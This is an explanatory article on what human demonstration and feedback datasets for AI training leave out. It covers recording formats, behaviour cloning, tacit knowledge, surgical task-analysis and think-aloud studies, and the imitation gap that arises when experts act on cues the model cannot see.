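# What Human Demonstration and Feedback Datasets Leave Out

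## What do these datasets record, and what can be missing from them?

Human demonstration and feedback datasets record people showing an AI system how to do a task or judging how well it did one. A large language model first learns to continue text from the web, but that alone does not make it follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on answers that people wrote for the purpose and on people's judgements of its outputs. Systems that operate a computer or move a robot arm learn from recordings of people doing those things. Producing these records is now an industry. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

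A demonstration is a record of a person doing a task that developers use to train a model to do the same task. That person is called the demonstrator. Annotators are paid to label, rate, compare or correct examples, and the same contractor often works as both demonstrator and annotator.

### Four kinds of record

The simplest record is a written answer. A contractor reads a prompt and writes the reply that a good assistant would give, and the dataset stores the two together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential case at OpenAI, which hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. They wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page, and the contractors made up the others. Developers have since sought longer pieces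 of work. OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI asked contractors for files from their past and present jobs, each with the request that had prompted it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which cites a report in Wired. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pairing to test AI models. A professional supplies a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, which takes an expert seven hours on average to produce.

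Ratings and comparisons record a judgement. In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two outputs and marks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several outputs at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of four outputs contains six pairs. Anthropic still uses people for this work. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) among the jobs given to workers from data platforms.

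Computer demonstrations are usually recorded as trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions, such as a screenshot, a click, the next screenshot and some typing. For *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), about 600 students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies recorded tasks on personal computers, and 22,625 of those tasks went into the dataset. *CUA-Suite* (2026) has denser recordings, with continuous video at 30 frames a second across 87 applications and a log of every click, drag, scroll and keystroke.

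Physical demonstrations are mainly collected by filming people or by having them steer a robot, and *MimicPlay* (2023) used both methods. Two cameras filmed a person's hand as they played with the objects in a scene, with no task to complete. Separately, a demonstrator steered a robot arm with a phone and worked the gripper with a button. Filming is quick and needs no robot, but the film lacks the robot commands that steering produces. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes large-scale filming in India, where factory workers are asked to wear GoPro cameras while they do their jobs.

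### How models learn from them

Written answers, trajectories and robot demonstrations can all enter training by the same route, behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from the recorded observations. Let *o* stand for an observation, *a* for the action that the person took, and π(a|o) for the probability that the model gives to that action after that observation. Training adjusts the model so as to

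maximise Σ log π(a|o), summed over all recorded pairs (o, a).

If the model gave the recorded action a probability of 0.01, that pair contributes −4.6 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69, and a probability of 1 contributes 0. Raising the sum therefore means raising the probability of what the person did. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, derives the formula from the probability of a whole trajectory, which is the product of the probabilities of the world's responses and the probabilities of the model's actions. The world's responses do not depend on the model's settings, so the formula leaves them out. For a written answer, the observation is the prompt plus the words so far, and the action is the next word.

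The symbol *o* covers only the data that the designers feed to the model. In DeepMind's virtual playroom, that was a 96-by-72-pixel image and some text. If a person responded to something outside *o*, the formula still rewards the model for predicting the action, even though the model has no access to what caused it.

Comparisons need a different method because they contain no action to copy. Developers use them to train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs and whose scores then guide further training. If r(A) is the score of output A, the usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is

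P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices annotators made. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every output's score doesn't change it. A comparison between two bad answers therefore doesn't record that both were bad.

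Ouyang and colleagues first trained a language model on the written answers, then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The 31,000 prompts for this last step had no human labels, so the reward model's scores replaced annotators' judgments. Those scores are based only on the text of the prompts and outputs.

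### One invoice, from the office to the file

An invented example shows what happens to a piece of work on its way into such a dataset. An accountant at a furniture firm has to correct a colleague's draft invoice before it goes to a customer. The draft bills for eight desks at $500 each, $4,000 in all. A paper delivery note beside the keyboard has a pencilled comment from the driver that one desk came back cracked. The manager calls to say that the money must arrive before the end of the month. The firm usually bills the full order and sends a credit note for damaged goods later, so the accountant opens the credit-note form. The accountant then closes it after remembering that this customer's payments office holds any invoice that does not match its delivery record. The accountant types 6 in the quantity field by mistake, corrects it to 7, checks that the total is $3,500, and saves the invoice.

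Suppose the accountant records this for a dataset built the way Wang and colleagues built theirs. Some of the job would be lost before recording began. The consent form forbids private or sensitive information, and tasks that contain it are rejected immediately, so the accountant would have to re-enact the job with an invented customer and without the pressure of a real month-end deadline. The project also required tasks of more than 15 steps, so a correction this small would probably have to become part of a longer task.

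The tool records video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is the description of buttons, fields and labels that software provides for screen readers. It doesn't record the delivery note, the phone call or what the accountant remembered about the customer. Afterwards the accountant types a sentence describing the goal, perhaps "Change the quantity on the invoice to seven and save it."

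A program then compresses the recording, because a few minutes of work can produce thousands of low-level signals, too many to train on efficiently. It keeps only the start and end points of each mouse movement, joins keystrokes into strings of text, and pairs each action with one still image from the video. For a click, it uses an image from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on the target would reveal which button to click. This discards most of the video, along with the pointer's wandering between the credit-note form and the quantity field.

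A language model then reviews every step, and training ignores the ones the model marks as wrong or redundant. These would probably include the mistaken 6 and the visit to the credit-note form. A model still uses the review comments when it writes reasoning text for later steps. This text is reconstructed reasoning, meaning a model's account, written afterwards, of why a person acted. Working from the goal, the screenshots and the actions, the model might write "the quantity should be seven, so the next step is to edit this field", which is plausible but doesn't mention the cracked desk.

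Finally, the designers choose what the trained model receives. Wang and colleagues gave theirs screenshots, three by default, and short descriptions of earlier steps, but not the accessibility tree. In this example, the model receives the goal sentence, some screenshots, a click on the quantity field, the number 7 and a click on "Save". A model can learn from this how to change a quantity in that program, but not how to find out that the quantity should be seven.

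Other formats would have recorded other parts of the same morning. A request-and-product pair would contain the manager's message and the corrected invoice, but not the customer's name or any of the steps between the message and the invoice. If the accountant, working as an annotator, chose between two draft emails explaining the change to the customer, the file would contain the prompt, both drafts and the choice. A camera on the accountant's head would have recorded the pencilled note and at most one side of the phone call.

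### Six kinds of omission

The losses in the invoice case fall into six kinds.

| What is missing | What it covers | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| What the person perceived | Sights, sounds and touch that reached the person but not the recorder | The pencilled delivery note; the urgency in the manager's voice |
| What they already knew | Facts, habits and skills from before the task | This customer holds back invoices that do not match its records |
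| Why they acted | The reason for taking this action and not another | Correcting the invoice now avoids a delay that a later credit note would cause |
| The goal, instructions and stakes | What counted as success, who asked for it, what failure would cost | The money must arrive before the end of the month |
| Who they were and how they worked | Experience, language, equipment, pay, time pressure | Years in the job; one screen or two; payment by the hour or by the task |
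| Errors and rejected options that were edited out | False starts, corrections, alternatives that the person considered | The mistaken 6; the credit-note form |

These categories overlap somewhat. A reason draws on knowledge, for instance, and the accountant's reason for avoiding a credit note makes little sense without the fact about the customer. But a dataset can easily include one without the other. A note reading "to avoid delay" would record the reason but omit the fact. The accountant may also use tacit knowledge, which they haven't put into words and perhaps couldn't, such as a sense that the draft looked wrong before any checking.

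A dataset can record an instruction word for word and still leave out the speaker's goal. In one episode from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a player who was apparently looking at a red toy aeroplane asked a partner to lift the object next to the magenta table. The partner lifted a blue keyboard that was there. The researchers counted the episode as a success, reasonably, since the keyboard fitted the instruction. The player may have meant the aeroplane, but the dataset doesn't record which object they had in mind.

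Information about the demonstrator helps in interpreting the rest of a dataset. Wang and colleagues warn that their annotators may not have known the most effective way to do a task, such as a keyboard shortcut. Without a record of each person's skill, we can't tell whether someone chose a roundabout method deliberately or didn't know a better one. Dataset creators can choose to record such information. The *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), a study of how people with vision impairments use computers, records system audio and accessibility settings alongside the screen, and tabulates participants' ages, years of computer use and types of impairment.

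Unlike the other five, errors are usually recorded, and someone then removes them. Many earlier projects asked for "gold" demonstrations with every step correct. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement, reasoning that a model that never sees a mistake has little chance to learn how to recover from one.

### Never captured, deleted or withheld

Hidden context is anything that influenced a person's action or judgement but is missing from the data the model learns from. It can mislead a model that imitates the person, though much of it is harmless. How hard it is to restore depends on where it was lost.

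Some information, like the pencilled note, was never captured. No later processing can recover it, so someone has to record the task again or ask the accountant. Whole tasks and people can also be missing. Patwardhan and colleagues ruled out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people, so the accountant's phone call might be enough to exclude the invoice task. Wang and colleagues note that their dataset lacks everyone who read about the risks and declined to take part.

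Other information was captured but then deleted. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI told its contractors to remove or anonymise personal details, confidential data and unreleased product plans before uploading their files, and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool for doing so. The motive is good, and lawyers in the same account worry that contractors will remove too little. But the customer's name, which a scrubber would remove first, is also the reason the accountant avoided the credit note. Recovering deleted details depends on who still has the raw file and whether they may lawfully use it.

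Information that was captured but withheld from the model is the easiest to restore, since engineers can change the input and retrain without collecting new demonstrations. The accessibility tree in the invoice case is one example. Another is a camera view in *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), in which people steered a robot through the difficult parts of a task and a model learned those parts by behaviour cloning. For one real-world task, hanging up a tool, the researchers left the robot's wrist camera out of the model's input because its view was completely blocked during the parts that people performed. Information can also be withheld only when the model acts. DeepMind's team used the playroom simulator's list of visible objects to help train its agents' vision, but the agents acted without it.

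The finished dataset often doesn't show which of these happened. If a trajectory has no mouse paths, the recorder may never have logged them or a script may have removed them, and the only way to find out is to read how the collection tool works.

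## How much of what experts know can they put into words?

When a recording lacks something, such as the accountant's memory of how one customer's payments office behaves, the collection tool could include a box for reasons, or a researcher could interview the accountant. Both methods depend on whether the accountant can answer. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much of a skill anyone can state, and psychologists have tried to measure it, often by studying surgeons, athletes and people solving puzzles.

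### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how they do it. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, notes that Polanyi's slogan leaves open what sort of "cannot" he meant. People might be unable to say everything they know at once but able to explain each piece when asked the right question, in which case a patient interviewer could draw it out. Or some pieces might be impossible to put into words, however patient the interviewer.

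The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by why it stays unsaid. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls it relational when there is no deep reason, as when the knower is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. He found many cases among physicists. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser that American laboratories already had working. No one managed to copy it from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned something essential from personal contact.

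The laser needed a short electrical lead. Some builders got the length right by copying an existing machine, without knowing that it mattered. Thornton objects that this can hardly count as tacit knowledge, since apparently nobody had the knowledge. A data collector would have learned nothing by asking those builders about the lead, but a photograph of the machine would have recorded the lead's length.

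Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi worked out that a rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. No human rides by this formula, but Collins thinks a robot with much faster reactions might, so he counts somatic knowledge as explicable in principle. Thornton replies that Collins has explained the task of cycling, not what the cyclist knows. This distinction matters for questionnaires because a survey of cyclists won't produce the formula, even though a physicist can write it down.

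Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins analysed the work of a master baker and concluded that machines could take over much of it, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. In another of his examples, a martial artist could win by smashing the opponent's head with a baseball bat, but this would not be a right move, because the group sets the standard for right moves. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a scientific explanation of social life may one day change that.

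Most activities involve all three kinds, and the accountant's morning probably did. The fact about the payments office is relational, because the accountant would have mentioned it if anyone had asked. Typing figures without looking at the keys is somatic. Knowing how apologetic an email about a cracked desk ought to sound is collective. A better questionnaire would easily elicit the fact about the payments office. It would reveal little about the typing, which sensors of movement, touch and force could capture more fully. The accountant could judge any particular draft of the email and offer some rules of thumb, but those rules wouldn't settle every new case.

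Some philosophers deny that there is any final limit to what can be put into words. *Knowing how and knowing that*, a chapter from a book on tacit knowledge, states their view as a principle: "All knowledge can be fully articulated, or codified, in context-independent terms." Cases like the bicycle formula support this view, since a skill that seemed beyond words turned out to have an equation. The usual reply is that written rules need interpreting. Told to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way, most people write 10, 12, 14. But someone could also obey the instruction "add 2" by writing another 2 on the end each time, producing 82, 822, 8222. A further rule to exclude this would itself need interpreting, so Collins concludes that a shared way of life has to supply the interpretation.

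Thornton thinks Collins makes too much of this. He argues that an ordinary explanation can be complete among people who share a language, and that it doesn't leave something out just because someone could read it perversely. The dispute is largely about the words "context-independent". An instruction can be enough for a colleague who shares the writer's background but not for a reader who doesn't. Even if someone could eventually write down every piece of knowledge, we couldn't infer much from that about how much a busy expert will say when asked.

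### What surgeons leave out when they teach

The usual explanation for experts' omissions is automatisation, in which years of practice blend the steps of a skill together until they need little conscious attention. A skilled typist no longer looks for each letter, and slows down when trying to follow the rules consciously. On this account, a skill starts as declarative knowledge, meaning facts a person can hold in mind and state, and becomes procedural knowledge, which the person can use but not inspect. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) argues that experts skip steps in their teaching because they have lost access to them.

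Their evidence came from three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California, all with a name as outstanding teachers in their department. Each performed a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, while a junior doctor watched and a video camera ran. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and to be as thorough as possible. Afterwards an investigator reviewed the videos and interviewed the surgeons with a series of probing questions. From the interviews the team built a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decisions, then counted how many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching. (The paper puts the number of decisions at 14 in some places and 16 in others. The published percentages fit 16.)

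*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study at the same university, on cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. Three experts taught the procedure on camera and were then interviewed. This time three other surgeons helped supply the reference list of 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. The table gives the share of these items that the teaching surgeons left out.

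| What the surgeons left out | Colonoscopy: each of three surgeons | Cricothyrotomy: average of three surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of an action or step | 39%, 54%, 50% | 51% |
| How to carry it out | 50%, 70%, 74% | 87% |
| Decisions | 57%, 75%, 62% | 73% |
| Clinical knowledge | Not counted separately | 71% |

The most consistent result is that experts are better at naming a step than at saying how to do it. A surgeon who says "now pass the splenic flexure" (a sharp bend in the bowel) tells the junior doctor which step the procedure has reached, but not what the hands are doing.

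Writers on medical training have turned results like these into a rule. In *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019) write that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of the analytical and critical decisions that a task requires. The two surgical studies found similar omission rates for decisions, an average of 65% for colonoscopy and 73% for cricothyrotomy. But each study had only three teaching surgeons, and the cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so the 73% represents about 11 omissions out of 15. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the rate would have fallen to 67%. The surgeons left out about 60% of all 46 items on that list, and both studies found that surgeons left out about half of the actions. So 70% is a fair summary of how often six surgeons at one university failed to mention decisions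 while teaching. It isn't a fixed rate for all experts, and it would have to be measured again for accountants or programmers.

There is also reason for some caution about the reference lists. The colonoscopy list came from one analyst's interviews with the same three surgeons, and there was no established standard to check it against. The cricothyrotomy list pooled several people's answers, and a pooled list will include things that one competent surgeon does differently or doesn't treat as a separate step, so some of the "omissions" may be disagreements.

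The counts also don't show that automatisation was the cause. A surgeon talking to a beginner may leave out details to avoid overwhelming them, or may assume they already know something. Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking each surgeon for a full description after the procedure, with no learner to consider, and report that the surgeons still left things out. The cricothyrotomy interviews give a better clue. Before the interviewer used any special technique, the surgeons described 44% of the 46 items on average. With prompting they reached 66%. This is an increase of half, although Zehnder and colleagues report the gain of 22 percentage points as "22% more steps". The surgeons could evidently still recall the extra items, which makes those items look relational in Collins's sense, meaning unsaid until somebody asked. The remaining third may be automatised, or may never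 have been part of how those surgeons worked.

### How structured interviews draw out more

The prompting in both studies came from cognitive task analysis, a family of more than 100 methods that use structured interviews and observation to identify the decisions and cues behind expert performance. According to Zehnder and colleagues, these methods follow roughly the same order. The analyst learns the basics of the task, decides what form the knowledge should take (such as a sequence of steps or a set of decisions), questions experts with a method suited to that form, checks the results, and writes them up for their intended use. In one widely used version, the critical decision method, the interviewer asks about an unusual incident, then asks what the expert noticed and decided at each point.

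Asking experts about specific incidents can bring out cues that a general question would miss. Zehnder and colleagues describe interviews of this kind with expert nurses in newborn intensive care about how they recognise the early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the cues the nurses used to diagnose it correctly, 36% appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. One of these was "sick eyes". A student who learns the phrase knows to check the baby's eyes, but it doesn't fully describe what a sick eye looks like, and the student would probably still need to see a few.

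*The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) shows how to combine separate interviews into one document. The researchers interviewed six trauma surgeons individually about the cricothyrotomy. Each surgeon had to give the goal, the equipment, the main steps, the reasons for and against doing the procedure, and the standard for success, as well as the alternatives at every decision and the conditions that would lead to each. The researchers wrote up each interview, sent it back for correction, merged the corrected versions and sent the merged text round again. They used it to write a checklist, a script for an instructor and a sheet for students to use while practising.

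Capturing expertise this way is slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and they say their own colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours.

The value of the extra detail depends on whether people learn more from it. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to their new course or the traditional one. On a 19-point checklist, scored by surgeons who did not know which course a learner had taken, the new course averaged 17.75 and the traditional one 15.14. A separate test of learners' knowledge of the procedure showed no reliable difference. The checklist result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checklist came from the same interviews as the new course, and its learners had practised with a sheet based on the checklist. The new course's instructor was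 also one of the surgeons whose knowledge had gone into the checklist.

Larger reviews have found similar results. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 studies with 327 learners. It reports benefits as standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. This lets researchers combine results from different tests, and anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The advantage of training based on cognitive task analysis was 1.36 for knowledge of the procedure and, among surgical trainees, 2.06 for technical performance. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.06 would put the average trainee in the new courses above about 98% of the comparison group. Zehnder and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of such instruction that reported a smaller benefit, 0.87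 on a similar scale.

Effects as big as 2.06 are rare in education, and this one comes from four small trials. Edwards and colleagues rated the overall risk of bias as "some concern", partly because the studies' original plans were not available to compare with their reports. Only seven of the 12 studies explained how they obtained the experts' knowledge, and only one followed outcomes in patients. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

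The reviewers also found that two trials with only medical students showed no advantage in technical performance. The reviewers suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use an expert's decision points. If so, a good interview gives learners part of what an expert knows, but they need to have much of the rest already.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

A cheaper way to collect an expert's thoughts is to have the expert say them aloud while working. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the standard theory of this method, known as think-aloud. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* (Whitehead, Taylor and Polman, 2015) summarises the theory's three levels of speech. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they put into words other things they are attending to, such as a smell,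 an image or a movement. At Level 3, they explain their thoughts or give their motives, as when a golfer says why a certain club suits the shot.

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, illustrate the simpler kind of speech with someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head. The person might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". A listener who knows arithmetic can work out that 6 times 24 is 144, 30 times 24 is 720, and the sum is still to come. But the speaker isn't trying to help anyone follow. To explain the calculation, the speaker would have to expand each fragment into a sentence, keep track of what the listener understood, and correct anything unclear.

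Ericsson and Simon argue that explaining one's thoughts brings in new ones and pushes people towards more orderly methods, because those are easier to describe. Merely voicing thoughts should leave their sequence unchanged. Researchers therefore tell participants to concentrate on the task and not to explain, and give them warm-up exercises to break the habit of explaining. A rationale, or stated reason for an action, is Level 3 speech by definition, so requiring contractors to give reasons on a form is more likely to change how they work than having them only voice their thoughts.

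The colonoscopy surgeons were explaining a procedure thoroughly for a junior doctor, not thinking aloud in this strict sense, so their omissions don't measure what a proper think-aloud would miss. Ericsson and Simon say that expert performers "have not automatized their thought processes", since experts who think aloud voice a good deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning. This conflicts less with the surgical studies than it seems to, because choosing a chess move, one of the tasks behind their claim, is mostly deliberation, while much of a colonoscopy is practised movement.

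Anyone who wants to use such speech to teach a student or train a model needs to know whether talking changes the performance, whether what people say is true, and whether it is complete. Researchers have studied the effect on performance far more than the other two.

### Does thinking aloud change performance?

Thinking aloud does not seem to change how well people perform, on average. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies that compared performance while speaking with performance in silence. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that they found no effect when participants only voiced their current thoughts, but that performance improved when researchers also asked for explanations. Both findings fit a theory that Ericsson had co-authored.

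An average near zero can still hide tasks where talking helps and tasks where it hurts. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four tasks:

- adding three three-digit numbers in their heads
- solving anagrams
- choosing the better of two gambles
- completing visual patterns known as Raven's matrices

A typical gamble offered a choice between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. Multiplying each chance by its payoff gives $2.21 and $2.32, so the second option is slightly better. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the additions by 14. It had no reliable effect on accuracy in the other two tasks. Students who thought aloud also took 7% to 44% longer, depending on the task.

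The theory gave some reason to expect thinking aloud to interfere with addition, because speaking competes with the effort of holding partial sums in memory, but no reason to expect it to affect the gambles. Thinking aloud did not hurt performance on the Raven's patterns, though that task had looked risky because students had to turn pictures into words. Russo and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet predict which tasks were safe, and advised researchers to always include a silent group. Their own figures are tentative, because only six students did each task under each condition. But Double and Birney describe another exception, in which older adults who thought aloud on Raven's matrices gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points, while younger adults did not.

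Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, ran a much larger test with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 8, 3, 5 and 5, a player could multiply 8 by 3, then add 5 and subtract 5. The researchers asked 640 people to think aloud while playing and had 60 play without that instruction. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the other group 53%. If thinking aloud made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, so the result is only suggestive. There was clearer evidence that the think-aloud group was slower, taking 125 seconds per problem compared with 118. Problems that were hard for one group were also hard for the other, which is some evidence that thinking aloud did not change how people solved them.

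Most of this research concerns mental work, but Whitehead and colleagues studied golf putting, where talking might make skilled players pay attention to movements they normally make automatically. They had 30 skilled golfers and 30 novices attempt 30 putts each, either in silence, thinking aloud, or thinking aloud with explanations. The silent golfers holed 6.6 putts on average, those thinking aloud 9.5, and those explaining 9.3, but these differences could be due to chance. The golfers were told not to talk during the stroke itself, so the experiment found no visible harm from talking between movements but didn't test talking during them.

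Describing a movement in words can also improve or impair a person's memory of it. Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean (2014), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*, showed 92 people short videos of fencing sequences. Half then wrote a detailed description of each sequence, and the other half did an unrelated word puzzle. Everyone then tried to pick the sequence out of four. Writing a description raised novices' accuracy from 70% to 90% and lowered that of intermediate fencers from 93% to 81%. Experts scored about 97% either way, so they had little room to improve.

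The researchers think intermediate fencers see more than they have words for, and that their poor descriptions then interfere with their good visual memory. The study tested memory after watching, and did not test fencing itself or thinking aloud. It is still a reason to be cautious about making moderately skilled people describe something in detail before they judge it.

### Is the report true?

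A person can perform a task normally and still give a false account of how they did it. Such accounts are hard to check because, as Russo and colleagues point out, there is no perfectly valid record of the person's thoughts to compare them with. Researchers can instead compare what people say during a task with what they say afterwards.

Russo and colleagues did this by having the same students solve other problems silently and report their thoughts immediately after each one. Students who saw only their own answer while reporting made fewer statements than students who had talked while solving, from 25% fewer on addition to 74% fewer on Raven's matrices. The loss was largest for early steps, where 82% of statements disappeared, compared with 30% for final steps.

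Students who saw the original problem again had the opposite trouble. On addition they made 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 from students who had talked while solving. With the numbers in front of them, they could work out what they must have thought, and Russo and colleagues suggest that such reconstruction may lead people to report thoughts they never had. Contractors who write down their reasons with the finished work still on the screen can reconstruct their thinking in much the same way.

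Whitehead and colleagues found a similar mismatch over a longer interval. Six experienced golfers played six holes while explaining their thoughts before and after each shot. They then discussed their decisions in interviews 10 minutes, 24 hours and 48 hours later, each covering two holes. Only 38–41% of the themes matched what they had said on the course. In the interviews, the golfers left out much of what they had said about the score and about preparation, such as taking a practice swing or picking a target.

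Forgetting alone can't explain this, since the match was as poor after 10 minutes as after two days. The interviewers' questions may have steered the golfers towards some topics. Part of the mismatch may also come from the coding, because two researchers who sorted a sample of the statements into themes agreed on only 71% of them. The mismatch also doesn't show which account was right. What the golfers said during the task is more likely to be right, because they had less time to forget or tidy up their account, but this is inferred from how errors arise rather than checked directly.

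### Is it complete?

Ericsson and Simon describe think-aloud speech as a relatively incomplete record of the knowledge and processes behind a performance. People can say aloud only what they are attending to, so they leave out anything that has become automatic, as well as background knowledge they rely on without bringing it to mind.

People also stop talking. Wurgaft and colleagues tried to prevent this with software that detected speech and prompted quiet participants every 20 seconds to say more. They also asked everyone after each problem how fully they had voiced their thoughts. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recorded attempts, about 19%, contained nothing relevant to the problem. After further exclusions, 541 of the 640 participants had usable recordings.

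The remaining transcripts have gaps that are harder to see. Only 9% of the attempts contained a subgoal, such as looking for a way to make 12 because 12 times 2 is 24. Players may seldom have thought that way, or they may often have done so without saying it, and the transcripts would look the same either way.

Ericsson and Simon interpret the fragments by analysing the task separately, listing the methods that someone with the right knowledge could have used, and checking which of them fit. This works well for 24 times 36, where "one forty four" almost certainly came from 6 times 24. The accountant's muttered "no, not a credit note" has many more possible explanations, and only someone who already knew about the customer's payments office could fill in the reason.

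## When does missing context spoil imitation?

The accountant's recording lacked the fact that explained the correction, and having the accountant think aloud might have added only a mutter about credit notes. Whether such a gap harms a model depends on whether the missing fact changed the accountant's action, whether something else on the screen revealed it, and whether it affects payment of the invoice. Researchers in imitation learning, the field that trains systems from demonstrations, have worked out mathematically when gaps matter. Their tests mostly use simulated driving, games and robots.

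### What a clone learns when a cue is missing

When an expert acts on both a recorded observation *o* and an unrecorded cue *u*, the probability that the expert takes action *a* is π_E(a|o,u). Behaviour cloning maximises Σ log π(a|o) over the recorded observation-action pairs, and this sum does not include *u*.

Take all the recorded moments that share the same *o*, and let f be the fraction in which the expert braked. If the clone brakes with probability q after that observation, these moments contribute, on average,

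f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is f/q − (1 − f)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = f. The best-fitting clone therefore brakes exactly as often as the expert did after that observation. The same argument works for any number of actions. With enough data, the expert's frequencies settle at their true values, which can be split up by cue:

π(a|o) = Σ P(u|o) π_E(a|o,u), summed over all values of u.

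The clone learns the expert's behaviour averaged over the cue, with each value of the cue weighted by how often it accompanies *o*. Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) and named the difference between expert and clone the imitation gap. More recordings of the same kind don't close the gap, because even a clone that fits its data perfectly learns only this average.

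Suppose a hazard is present in 30% of driving episodes, the expert brakes in exactly those episodes, and the camera doesn't capture the hazard. The formula gives the clone a braking probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, whether or not there is a hazard. The clone correctly brakes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of episodes and correctly drives on in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so it is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a car that never brakes.

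| Policy | Right action | Hazard missed | Needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clone | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Never brake | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Always brake | 30% | 0% | 70% |

Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which is wrong for driving. If missing a hazard is ten times as bad as a needless stop, the average harm per episode, measured in needless stops, is 2.31 for the clone, 3.0 for never braking and 0.7 for always braking. The clone now beats the car that never brakes but does much worse than the one that always does. Its average harm is always 30% that of always braking plus 70% that of never braking, so it can't beat the better of the two, however the errors are weighted. Designers can also make a model take its most probable action every time instead of choosing at random. Here, the car would then never brake, so it would be more accurate than the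 clone but avoid no hazards.

### Experts who know too much

A well-informed expert may also never show the behaviour that a less informed learner needs. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game with four doors. The first door opens only with a secret code and pays 1. One of the other three hides a prize of 2, and the other two each carry a penalty of 2. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that door. A clone without that knowledge opens one of the three at random and averages −2/3. It would do better to find the code by trial and error and then collect 1 every time, but no demonstration shows anyone trying the first door.

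In another of their examples, a goal lies at one end of a corridor and the learner can see only a few squares. The learner should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the expert sees the goal from the start and never needs to turn back, so a learner trained to copy it steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. In experiments with a two-dimensional version, learners did better when they imitated teachers whose field of view was closer to their own.

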